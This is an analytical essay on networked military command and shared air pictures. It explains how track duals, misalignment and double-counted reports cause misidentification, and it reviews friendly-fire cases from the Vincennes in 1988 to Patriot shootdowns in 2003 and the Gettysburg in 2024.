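Colonel Harry Tunnell, who commanded a US Army Stryker brigade around Kandahar in 2009 and 2010, thought that networks had served it well. In *Task Force Stryker Network-Centric Operations in Afghanistan* (2011), he reports that several hundred people worked in or directly for the brigade's main command post. He also had a mobile post of four to six armoured vehicles, because he believed that no screen could replace a commander's own view of the battlefield.

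On the evening of 1 September 2009, drone operators saw people digging in a road junction, in an area where insurgents often planted bombs. Tunnell and one of his battalion commanders watched the video at the same time from separate posts, and the battalion attacked from the air. Other men took the casualties to a compound several kilometres away, where at least 15 more people, many of them armed, joined them. The battalion commander began preparing a request to hit the compound with precision artillery or mortar fire.

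Tunnell's post had a text-chat link to the people controlling the surveillance, and they identified the compound as a possible mosque. His intelligence officer asked for their reasons, and Tunnell found them convincing and stopped the planning. American and Afghan soldiers then went to the compound and confirmed that it was a mosque.

A senior officer watching a subordinate's battle probably prevented a strike on a mosque that evening. He could do so partly because the battalion's post had the video but no chat link to the observers. With the link, the battalion commander could have asked them himself, although a second opinion on a strike in a built-up area would still have been useful.

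Tunnell dealt with information overload through what he calls "triage". His analysts had to know what the commander most needed and used that to decide which data to put into a database. Even so, the brigade's mapping section collected more than 800 layers of information, and the intelligence section drew on nearly 50 sources. One database took ten months to become useful enough to show even part of its potential. Tunnell concludes that such rapid results with so little collateral damage would have been impossible without the network, but he was judging his own brigade and doesn't compare it with any other.

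### When technology fits an organisation

Lindsay explains such mixed results by the match between a military problem and the organisation that faces it. A constrained problem has a few simple, well-defined parts, while an unconstrained one has many, and they are ambiguous and keep changing. An organisation may regulate its units closely or let them organise themselves. The combinations give four patterns, and Lindsay has a case for each:

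| | Closely regulated units | Self-organising units |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained problem** | Managed practice, which helps: the Royal Air Force's radar system in the Battle of Britain, 1940 | Problematic practice, which harms: the poorly coordinated targeting behind the accidental bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 |
| **Unconstrained problem** | Insulated practice, which harms: a special operations force in Iraq, 2007–08 | Adaptive practice, which can help: FalconView, mission-planning software that grew out of its users' own efforts |

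The unit Lindsay observed in Iraq preferred attacking insurgents to negotiating with local people, and its information systems were good at finding insurgents to attack. The systems left out most of the province's tribal politics, so the unit could not easily notice that its raids might be the wrong approach. Faster links or a larger database would have helped the unit find more people to raid.

The scheme is easier to apply to past wars than to the next one, because a problem tends to look well-defined once somebody has solved it. The patterns also change, as when the drone campaigns moved from improvisation to heavy regulation and then partly back toward improvisation.

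In *Command* (2019), the British sociologist Anthony King compares division commanders of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries and emphasizes the growing range of their work. A general in the world wars usually directed fewer kinds of forces on a narrower front, and one capable person could master the job. A modern division may have to combine ground fighting with air strikes, drones, public messaging and local politics over a much wider area. No individual can follow all of it, so commanders share decisions with deputies and senior staff officers, which King calls collective command.

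If King is right, a large headquarters is partly a reasonable response to a harder job, and the Army could not simply cut it back to its old size. Minami and Rhodes partly allow for this, since their simulated command posts also slowed down when they took on more functions. King's argument also implies that units sharing drones, aircraft and artillery cannot act as independently as the traditional idea of mission command supposes. A captain who needs another unit's drone for an hour has to arrange it with somebody, usually over the network.

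## How one unit's error becomes every unit's picture

The captain who borrows another unit's drone knows whose drone it is, but the tracks in a shared air picture come from many units at once, and a crew often cannot tell from the screen how well the reporting unit could see the aircraft. In 2000 the Pentagon started the Single Integrated Air Picture programme, which aimed to make such pictures reliable by giving every aircraft exactly one track on every unit's display. *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP)* (Fairbairn, Wilson and colleagues, 2006), written by the officers who ran the programme, lists "duals" (one aircraft shown as two tracks), "swaps" (the tracks of two aircraft exchanged) and "merges" (two aircraft shown as one) as possible causes of friendly fire.

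### Where a shared track goes wrong

Suppose two warships detect the same airliner, and ship A sends its track to ship B. Each ship's computer calculates the airliner's location from the radar's range and bearing and the ship's own position and heading. If the two tracks are close enough in position, height and speed, ship B's computer treats them as one aircraft and adopts the shared track number. Otherwise it shows ship A's track as a second aircraft.

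This works only if the two ships' sensors are aligned with each other. If ship B's radar is one degree out, an airliner 100 nautical miles away appears about 1.7 miles to one side of its true position. An opposite error on ship A could put the two reports more than three miles apart. A computer that matches tracks only within two miles would then show two airliners. Raising the limit to five miles would fix that, but two aircraft flying four miles apart might then appear as one. No limit avoids both mistakes, so navies try to remove the misalignment by comparing the ships' tracks of the same aircraft and correcting for the difference, a procedure the US Navy calls gridlock. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) lists poor gridlock as one of several causes of position error, along with unsynchronized clocks and faults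 in the tracking software.

A dual track makes an attack look larger than it is, and a crew may waste a missile on an aircraft that doesn't exist. The danger is greater if the two tracks carry different identities. A friendly fighter's correct IFF reply may attach to one track while the other stays "unknown" or becomes "hostile", and a crew that fires at the second track is firing at the fighter. When a friendly fighter closes on an enemy and the two merge into a single track, a crew may overlook the enemy if the track is labelled "friend", or fire on the fighter if it is labelled "hostile".

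The computer files an aircraft's identity, and whatever else operators have learned about it, under its track number. If a radar loses an aircraft behind a hill and finds it again, the computer may open a new track with a new number, and the old information may not carry over. Correcting a dual can also change the number, which may cause new errors. An officer who asks about an old number may get an answer about a different aircraft, as probably happened aboard the USS *Vincennes* before it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

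Numbers and labels can also move between aircraft that fly close together. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E (2012), found that software on the E-2D, the US Navy's carrier-based radar aircraft, swapped the identity labels of aircraft that crossed or flew near one another. The crew had to correct the labels by hand. This happened when there were many targets and the crew had the least time to make corrections.

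An identity label is also a conclusion, and it usually travels without all the evidence behind it. A crew that receives a "hostile" track may not know whether the sender recognised an enemy radar signal or only got no IFF reply. GAO's *Joint Military Operations* (1998), an audit for the US Congress, criticised how the Pentagon certified that its command systems could work together. According to Nextgov's *GAO* (1998), software problems during one joint exercise led some systems to accept mislabelled data that marked a commercial aircraft as hostile, and units then shot down the simulated airliner. One of the systems involved had been modified but not recertified.

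Old data can look current because a receiving computer normally keeps moving a track's symbol along its last known course between reports. If a jet flying at 450 knots made a sharp right-angle turn 40 seconds ago and no report has arrived since, the jet and its symbol are each five nautical miles from the turning point and about seven miles apart. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force did not score timeliness separately, because delay shows up in its other measures as dual tracks, dropped tracks and disagreement between units.

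### Counting one report twice

Even a sound report can mislead if it returns by another route. Suppose that 1 per cent of the contacts in an area are hostile, and that a certain report is 20 times likelier if a contact is hostile than if it is not. The chance that a contact is hostile, given the report, follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds:

new odds = old odds × 20

The odds before any report are 1 to 99. One report multiplies them by 20, giving 20 to 99, which is a chance of 20/119, or about 17 per cent. If a second unit passes the same report on and the crew mistake it for fresh evidence, they multiply by 20 again and get 400 to 99, or about 80 per cent. Counting it a third time gives 8,000 to 99, or about 99 per cent.

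A crew that mistakes an echo of a report for independent confirmation will greatly overestimate the chance that a contact is hostile. Suppose 100 of 10,000 contacts are hostile, and a sensor reports 80 of those as hostile along with 4 per cent of the others, which is 396. Only 80 of the 476 reported contacts are then hostile. An independent sensor of the same quality would confirm about 64 of the 80 and 16 of the 396, so a contact reported by both would have an 80 per cent chance of being hostile. An echo of the first report would appear to confirm all 476. If the crew therefore believed that each of these had an 80 per cent chance of being hostile and fired at them all, it would be wrong about five times out of six.

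Common-mode error has much the same effect even when two units use their own sensors. If an airliner's transponder is broken, two ships can each send it an IFF query and get no reply, but the second failure to reply adds almost no information.

### The same fault in position estimates

Tracking computers combine position reports by weighting each according to its variance, the average squared error. Take one coordinate of an aircraft's position and two reports *x*₁ and *x*₂, with variances *P*₁ and *P*₂. If their errors are independent, the best combination is:

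1/*P* = 1/*P*₁ + 1/*P*₂

*x* = *P*(*x*₁/*P*₁ + *x*₂/*P*₂)

Two reports with a variance of 100 square metres, a typical error of 10 metres, combine to give 50, because independent errors partly cancel. If both reports rest on the same radar data, though, they contain the same error, and nothing cancels. The true variance is still 100. Each further count reduces the computed variance again and leaves the real error unchanged:

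| Times counted | Computed chance hostile | Correct chance | Computed variance | Correct variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80% | 17% | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 99% | 17% | 33 | 100 |

The false precision makes it harder to correct the track later. After ten counts the computed variance is 10. If a new, independent radar measurement with a variance of 100 puts the aircraft 60 metres from the current estimate, the computer gives the new measurement a tenth of the weight of the old estimate and moves the track by about 5 metres. With the correct variance of 100, it would have moved the track by 30 metres.

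Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, show this in a road traffic simulation where a car and a truck both track a van approaching a junction and repeatedly exchange their estimates. Combining the estimates as if they were independent works fairly well at first. But as the same information is counted more than once, the combined estimate becomes too confident, and the track overshoots when the van turns left. The simulation is a single illustrative run, but they describe its result as typical.

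Two trackers can make related errors without exchanging any information. Each predicts the target's movement from a model, and an unexpected turn makes both predictions wrong in the same direction. Sensors that interfere with each other have a similar effect.

### Covariance intersection

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a method in 1997 for combining estimates when nobody knows how far they share the same errors. For one coordinate, covariance intersection uses these formulas:

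1/*P* = *ω*/*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*)/*P*₂

*x* = *P*(*ω* *x*₁/*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*)*x*₂/*P*₂)

The weight *ω* lies between 0 and 1, and the computer chooses the value that makes *P* smallest. These are the formulas for independent reports with one change, which is that the weights now add up to 1 instead of 2. Two reports with variance 100 give

1/*P* = *ω*/100 + (1 − *ω*)/100 = 1/100

so *P* is 100 whatever the weight, and the repeated report adds no false precision. The same weighting works for identity evidence. If two units each hold odds of 20 to 99 from the same report, then (20/99)^*ω* × (20/99)^(1 − *ω*) is still 20/99, or 17 per cent.

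Covariance intersection can overstate uncertainty. If the two reports had been independent, the correct variance would have been 50, but the method would still have returned 100. For a single coordinate, the variance it returns is never lower than that of the better report. Forsling and colleagues give an example with variances of 1 and 4, in which the method keeps the first report and discards the second.

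Covariance intersection helps more with a full position than with a single coordinate. For a full position, *P* becomes a matrix that describes the error in each direction. Suppose one radar has a variance of 1 from north to south and 100 from east to west, and a second radar, off to one side, has the reverse. Combining them with equal weights gives a variance of about 2 in each direction, compared with about 1 if the errors were known to be independent. Even with this caution, the result is much better than the variance of 100 that either radar alone has in its worse direction.

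The method guarantees only that the combined variance is not too small, and only if the input variances were not too small. A misaligned radar that reports a small variance breaks that condition. The computer must also determine whether two tracks belong to the same aircraft before it applies the method.

### The usual defences and what they cost

Most military data links make one unit responsible for reporting each track. This is usually the unit with the best data on the aircraft, and another unit takes over if its own data becomes clearly better or if the first unit stops reporting. The other units can use the track but do not send it back as their own. This arrangement prevents most echoes and saves radio capacity.

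Making one unit responsible for reporting each aircraft discards independent evidence, because the network does not use data from a second radar that sees the same aircraft. Everyone depends on the responsible unit, so its mistakes in position or identity reach every screen. The rule also depends on correctly matching reports of the same aircraft. If misalignment makes one airliner look like two, two units can each take responsibility for it while following the rule. The rule does not cover voice reports, so people can still repeat a report to someone who has already seen it on the screen.

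Another defence is to label each piece of information with its origin, so that a receiver can recognise a report it has already counted. This works for a few units that exchange simple reports. Once computers combine estimates and send on the results, each label has to list everything that went into the estimate, and the lists grow with every exchange. Forsling and colleagues write that in a large network it quickly becomes impossible to keep track of which sensor supplied what. Sending everything to one centre would allow the best possible combination of the data, but would give the network a single point of failure.

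Units in the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which lets one ship fire using another's radar data, exchange the measurements themselves instead of finished tracks. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an article from the laboratory that led the system's development, calls them "unfiltered sensor measurements". Since each unit builds its tracks from the original data, it can count each measurement once. But this takes much more radio capacity, and every unit has to know precisely how the others' sensors are aligned. An error in the common software could also produce the same false track on every ship, and crews might well take that agreement for confirmation.

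Systems use time limits to handle old data, deleting a track or warning operators when nobody has updated it for a set period. With a one-minute limit, a jet flying at 450 knots can move 7.5 nautical miles before the system reacts. A much shorter limit deletes the tracks of real aircraft whenever a hill or a crowded radio channel interrupts the reports, and those tracks may come back with new numbers and no identities.

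### Measuring the single air picture

The SIAP programme needed to measure these faults before it could show that it had reduced them. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force defined eight attributes of an air picture. Three of them concern how well tracks correspond to real aircraft:

- Completeness is the share of real aircraft that have at least one track.
- Clarity has two parts, the number of tracks per tracked aircraft (ideally 1) and the percentage of tracks that correspond to no aircraft at all.
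- Continuity measures how often an aircraft's track number changes, and how much of its flight its longest unbroken track covers.

Suppose ten aircraft are flying and a ship has 12 tracks, of which 11 belong to nine of the aircraft and one is false. Completeness is 90 per cent, there are 11/9 or about 1.2 tracks per tracked aircraft, and 8 per cent of the tracks are false. Another attribute covers the accuracy of position and speed, and three cover identity: whether tracked aircraft have been given an identity, whether it is correct, and whether several tracks on one aircraft give it conflicting identities.

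The eighth attribute, commonality, is the share of tracks that every unit holds with the same number, position and identity. It usually falls as units join, because a track stops counting as common if even one unit gives it a different number. Commonality measures agreement, and units can agree on something false. If every ship shows an airliner as hostile, with the same number and position, that track scores perfectly for commonality and fails only on identity correctness. A commander can therefore infer from matching screens that the network is working, but not that the label is right.

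Measuring correctness requires knowing what was really in the sky. That is easy in a simulation, but the task force notes that in a live exercise with ordinary air traffic nearby, it is not always possible to tell a false track from an unexpected airliner.

### What tests found

Networked units can share a good air picture. During a large exercise in early 2000, an Aegis destroyer exchanged tracks with an Army Patriot battery, a Marine Corps air control unit, and Navy and Air Force radar aircraft. An official who helped manage the exercise told the U.S. Naval Institute (2000) that a joint control team had maintained a single air picture throughout. The official added that the team's controllers were experienced, so the result may be due as much to their skill at spotting and fixing faults as to the links.

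The SIAP programme tried to build that reliability into the equipment. Fairbairn and colleagues traced many faults to ambiguous written standards, which manufacturers could interpret differently. The programme first planned a new specification to cure what it called the "deadly sins" of the air picture, but managers decided that writing one for every ship, aircraft and battery was too risky and "exorbitantly expensive". They turned to a computer model of correct behaviour, which each service would build into its own systems. One difficulty they foresaw was running the model on older systems, which had limited computing power and bandwidth.

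The services never completed this plan. By February 2010 the U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) described SIAP in the past tense, and the Army and Navy were to salvage any usable parts of the model for a smaller project, the Joint Track Manager. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) planned no SIAP money from fiscal 2011 on, after a total of $362 million. It also listed faults still to be corrected in the interface between CEC and the older data links. These included mismatched track numbers and problems with track matching and identity management, all of which the SIAP programme had set out to solve ten years earlier.

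CEC had a similar history. DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* reports that tests of the airborne version in 2004 found faults already seen on ships in 2001, although the Navy had corrected or reduced most of them by the following year. A new version for the E-2D then did worse than the one it replaced. In tests from September 2012 to mid-2013, DOT&E found that errors in aligning one unit's sensors with another's seriously reduced the agreement between their tracks, and that duals were far more numerous than in the past. The equipment seldom broke down badly enough to end a mission, and DOT&E judged it suitable for service but "not operationally effective". A plan in DOT&E's *E-2D Advanced Hawkeye*, from the 2015 test year, put off the remedy until late 2018.

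In fiscal 2016 tests, the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft also had trouble consistently combining data from its own sensors and from others into a single track, Inside Defense reported. Testers look for faults, often in new software that its makers are still correcting, so these results do not describe ordinary operations at sea. The public summaries also leave out the rates, so it is impossible to work out how many aircraft appeared twice or how often a crew would have fired at the wrong one. They do establish that misalignment and duals persisted for more than a decade after the Pentagon had named and defined them.

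CJADC2, the current plan to connect all US forces, extends the problem beyond aircraft to targets on land, at sea and in space. The Pentagon asked for more than $1.4 billion for it in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Defense Command and Control*. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that GAO found the Pentagon had not yet built a comprehensive framework to monitor progress or coordinate investment across the department.

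## Misidentification in networked air defence

Tests of a shared air picture stop before anyone fires. After a crew shoots down a friendly or civilian aircraft, investigators can compare computer records with what people believed to work out who had the correct information and why it did not reach the officer who fired. The fullest public records cover the shootdowns of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and two allied aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. The US Navy has also investigated a cruiser's shootdown of an American fighter in 2024.

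### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. An Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used, and followed its usual route, climbing towards the ship. Seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from the *Vincennes* hit the airliner and killed everyone on board, about 290 people.

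The *Vincennes* had Aegis, the Navy's most advanced combination of radar, computers, displays and missiles. It exchanged tracks over Link 11 with the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which produced the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had tapes of the cruiser's radar tracks, IFF replies, link messages and many of its operators' button presses. The tapes showed that the airliner climbed steadily inside its air corridor and transmitted its assigned civilian IFF code throughout.

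The mistake began with an IFF reading. Military aircraft and airliners both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft reply in Mode II. Soon after the airliner took off, the identification supervisor selected it and sent it a query from a separate IFF unit. The unit's range setting did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand, and he left it alone for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on for several miles. The unit therefore kept accepting replies from where the airliner had been when he selected it. It received a Mode II reply with code 1100, which American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

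The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over an internal voice circuit, and another operator labelled the track "F-14" on the large shared screens. An officer on the *Vincennes* then told the task force commander in Bahrain that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that the ship intended to fire at 20 miles unless the plane turned away. The commander agreed, but ordered the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable real-time data link, so his staff could not check the report against the ships' own tracks.

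The captain, Will Rogers, held his fire at 20 miles. When the airliner was between 15 and 12 miles away, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was descending, although his console should have shown it climbing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested this was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed the reports on without checking his own console. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable.

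Three other operators also believed that the aircraft was descending. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that it was unclear whether they had reached this belief independently. If they had picked it up from the voice circuit, their agreement was double counting. That evening, more than nine hours after the shooting, the ship's written report still contained the errors:

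| | Ship's report that evening | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | F-14 | Civilian IFF code, no Mode II reply |
| Height at firing | 7,800 feet, descending | About 13,000 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| Mode III code | 6675 | 6760 |

One operator remembered the airliner being at 7,800 feet, a figure Fogarty's team traced to its height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as the wreck fell towards the sea.

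### What the *Sides* knew

Several people had information suggesting that the aircraft might be civilian. An officer standing near Rogers saw it climbing and called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement, but the crew continued to treat it as an F-14. On the *Sides*, two operators read the aircraft's civilian code and concluded that it was a "haj" flight, the crews' name for the regular service to the Arabian side of the Gulf. One of them recalled that they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it.

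Accounts differ on what the frigate's captain, Commander David Carlson, concluded. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, an official US Navy history, writes that Carlson judged the aircraft to be a civilian airliner but did not pass this on because he assumed that the cruiser's radar gave a better picture than his own. The US Department of Defense investigation records a weaker judgment, that Carlson considered the contact no threat because it would pass clear of his ship, it gave off no radar signals, F-14s had little ability to attack ships and no F-14 had ever done so.

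Carlson's account, in an article the U.S. Naval Institute published five years later, supports the weaker version. He was still thinking of the contact as an F-14 when he heard Rogers announce that he would shoot. He could not see why, and went through the evidence again. He then reasoned that Rogers must know something he did not, because the cruiser had Aegis and an intelligence team aboard. He did not learn until after the missiles hit that his own operators had recognised the contact as an airliner.

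Neither the correct identification nor the doubts of the ship's captain, Carlson, about the threat left the *Sides*, and the identification probably never reached him. Link 11 gave both crews the same aircraft's position, height and speed, but nobody used the voice radio to say that the two ships had interpreted the data differently. Carlson accepted some responsibility. He thought he might have told Rogers that the contact looked like an airliner if he had pressed for another look and his operators had come forward.

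### Track numbers 4474 and 4131

The *Vincennes* first reported the airliner over the link as track 4474, while the *Sides* reported it as 4131. The computer on the *Vincennes* matched the two reports and adopted the number from the *Sides*. That left 4474 free, and Rogers later wrote that another American ship had given it to a Navy attack aircraft far to the south-east.

Cox states as fact that Rogers then asked what 4474 was doing and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the other aircraft. Fogarty's team ruled out a mix-up of tracks because they found that the link had never shown two aircraft under the number 4131. That finding does not fully rule out Cox's version, in which the confusion concerned the abandoned number, 4474.

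The tapes give the theory some support. While the airliner was between 25 and 20 miles away, an operator selected 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft with that number was 110 miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, very close to the incorrect speed in the ship's report. The U.S. Naval Institute article objects that Rogers had already announced his intention to fire before the airliner reached 20 miles. However, he did not fire then, and he made the final decision more than a minute later, so a false report could still have influenced him.

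The reused number could not have accounted for everything, because the computer dropped 4474 forty seconds after the operator selected it, but the coordinator continued to report a descent until the missiles left the ship. It probably explains an early report of high speed or descent better than it explains the later ones. The tapes cannot settle the matter because they did not record what Rogers and his two closest advisers did at their own consoles.

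### Whether better information would have stopped the shot

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have acted the same way, because the aircraft was heading for the ship during a gun battle and did not answer warnings. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his computer system.

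Crowe argued that each error was harmless on its own. Taken together, the evidence made a stronger case for holding fire, because the aircraft was climbing, inside a civil air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. Crowe pointed out that a hostile aircraft could have done any of these things as a disguise, but an attacker that did all of them and kept climbing as it neared its target was much less likely than a late airliner. The flight had left 27 minutes late, which is partly why checking the timetable did not help.

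Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Fogarty's team observed that naval weapons could often engage targets farther away, and sooner, than sensors could identify them. The U.S. Naval Institute article argues that Rogers created some of the pressure himself by chasing the gunboats at top speed for half an hour. The chase took the *Vincennes* into Iranian territorial waters, which the public version of the official report left out.

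Fogarty recommended no punishment. Crist issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the false height reports, but Crowe advised against it and the defence secretary had it withdrawn. The Navy later awarded Rogers the Legion of Merit for his service in command. Crowe held that Aegis had worked as designed, but he asked for displays that separated crucial information from the rest, and for a sign on the large screens showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Those screens could not show height, so anyone who wanted it had to look at a smaller readout. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on how the buying and development of software contribute to military accidents, uses the shootdown as one of its four main cases.

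### The Tornado and a battery without its communications

Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Patriot crews also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

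The first was a British Tornado, which was returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March as the second of a pair and had just begun to descend. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the Patriot computer misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile flying directly at the battery. The computer classified objects partly by flight path and partly by whether they answered IFF, and its criteria covered many kinds of missile from around the world. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

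The Tornado did not respond to the battery's encrypted IFF query. Ground crew had checked the aircraft's IFF equipment before the engines started, but the board concluded that it had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the cockpit gave no warning. The battery could not query the aircraft in Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using, because it did not have the codes loaded. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

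The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no digital picture of the surrounding airspace. The board thought that this isolation might also explain the missing codes. It believed that a crew with the wider picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. The missing link seems to have contributed to the deaths, so the Tornado case supports networking, as long as the equipment is in place before the battery goes into action.

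### The F/A-18 and an order that fired a missile

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. According to *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), who studied the losses as a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, batteries left their computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

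On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from near Karbala, in central Iraq. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, US Central Command found that a battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified its coordination centre, which wrongly designated the jet's path as a missile track. An officer in the battalion's command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the missile killed the pilot.

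The headquarters could have checked the battery's mistaken report, but it adopted the battery's identification and sent back an instruction based on it. The standby rule made the error worse, because the command that normally meant "prepare" now had the effect of "fire".

The origin of the false track is uncertain, although popular accounts often blame interference between overlapping Patriot radars. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar but does not identify the source of the interference. Central Command's summary, as reported, says only that the battery misidentified the plane. It is therefore unclear whether the computer misread the real jet or displayed a missile that did not exist.

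Aircraft also fired on friendly air defences. On 25 March a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it, FlightGlobal reported. The Defense Science Board says the attacker believed the battery was an enemy missile system.

### Why Patriot crews trusted the wrong tracks

The Defense Science Board blamed three weaknesses. Mode IV, the encrypted form of IFF, performed very poorly. Air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Patriot was also largely automatic, and its operators were trained to trust the software, an approach better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace with many friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine missiles, or more than 4,000 sorties per missile.

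Friendly flights so outnumber missiles that a missing IFF reply is much weaker evidence of a missile than it seems. Suppose that friendly aircraft fail to reply 2 per cent of the time and that missiles never reply. Silence is then 50 times more likely from a missile than from a friendly aircraft. But among 4,000 friendly flights and one missile, 80 friendly flights will also be silent, so 80 of the 81 silent contacts are friendly. If 40 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to reply, there are 1,600 silent friendly flights for each missile. These rates are only illustrative, but at any plausible rate a crew also needs strong evidence from the flight path. The Tornado's path met Patriot's very broad criteria simply because it was coming in to land.

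In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traces the losses to decisions made years earlier. Tests had repeatedly found that Patriot's automatic engagement software misclassified aircraft and missiles. Developers did not fully correct the faults, and neither the training courses nor the written procedures covered them. Success against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key posts.

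Hawley puts the time available before the Tornado shot at less than ten seconds, while the British board puts it at about a minute, though the two may be measuring different intervals. The board's figure deserves more weight because it had witness statements from both countries. A minute is long enough for a headquarters with a working link to answer a question.

The problems proved hard to fix. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, improving Mode IV and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army wrote new software and tried out a larger battalion command post, modelled on the control rooms of Aegis ships, to replace the two people in a van who had been making engagement decisions. In a test of these changes around 2006, Hawley's team found that crews still fired at simulated friendly aircraft far too often. Computers dropped tracks or matched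 them wrongly, and links failed, much as they had in Iraq. The team also thought the crews had too little training, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem lay in the new design.

### The *Gettysburg*

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, escorting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea, shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18s. Both crew members ejected and survived. Navy investigators found that the cruiser's Link 16 and IFF were degraded and that the sailors at the consoles did not know about the faults. Nobody ordered a cease-fire for nearly five minutes. The investigators blamed training, a lack of cohesion and the captain's decision to fire.

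The crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado at least knew that their communications equipment had not arrived. The *Gettysburg*'s watchstanders had screens that appeared to show a shared picture, and they had no reason to treat gaps in it as weaker evidence. In the earlier example, a missing IFF reply favours a missile by 50 to 1 when 2 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to answer, but by only 2.5 to 1 when 40 per cent fail to answer. A crew that is unaware of the fault will give the missing reply too much weight.

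The correct identification was not hard to make in principle, because people on the carrier knew that its own fighters were in the air. Nearly five minutes is also longer than Rogers had in 1988 between learning of the airliner and deciding to fire. The lack of a cease-fire order therefore suggests problems with how people communicated as well as with the equipment.

The Navy has since made software repairs to address the equipment faults, but crews will also need to notice when a link or an IFF set stops working properly. The Tornado inquiry had produced the same lesson twenty years earlier, when the Royal Air Force's strike commander recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off.

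### Aircraft lost in 2026

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran. Kuwait has acknowledged that this was friendly fire, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, published while an investigation was still under way. Anonymous sources told *The Wall Street Journal* that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible, but many others suspected a Patriot battery operated by Kuwait.

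What can be learned from the loss depends on whether a Patriot crew or a fighter pilot fired. A Patriot crew would have relied on radar tracks and a computer's classification, as in 2003. A fighter pilot might have been able to see the other aircraft, and would have depended on different IFF equipment and on instructions from controllers. Until investigators publish their findings, the loss is evidence that friendly fire still happens among forces with modern American equipment, but not that a data link or an automated system caused it.

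An F-16 was lost off Oman in December 2026, and it is for investigators to determine the cause. Even Fogarty's quick inquiry took 25 days. The F-16 should not be counted as a friendly-fire loss unless an inquiry finds that it was one.

### Counting the mistakes that networks prevent

Two friendly aircraft in 2003 can look like a high or a very low rate of error, depending on the comparison:

- Of the 11 times that American Patriot units fired on a target, two were at friendly aircraft, or 18 per cent.
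- Of about 41,000 coalition sorties, Patriot shot down one in 20,500.
- If each of the roughly 60 batteries had seen every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to make a mistake, and crews made one for every 1.2 million.

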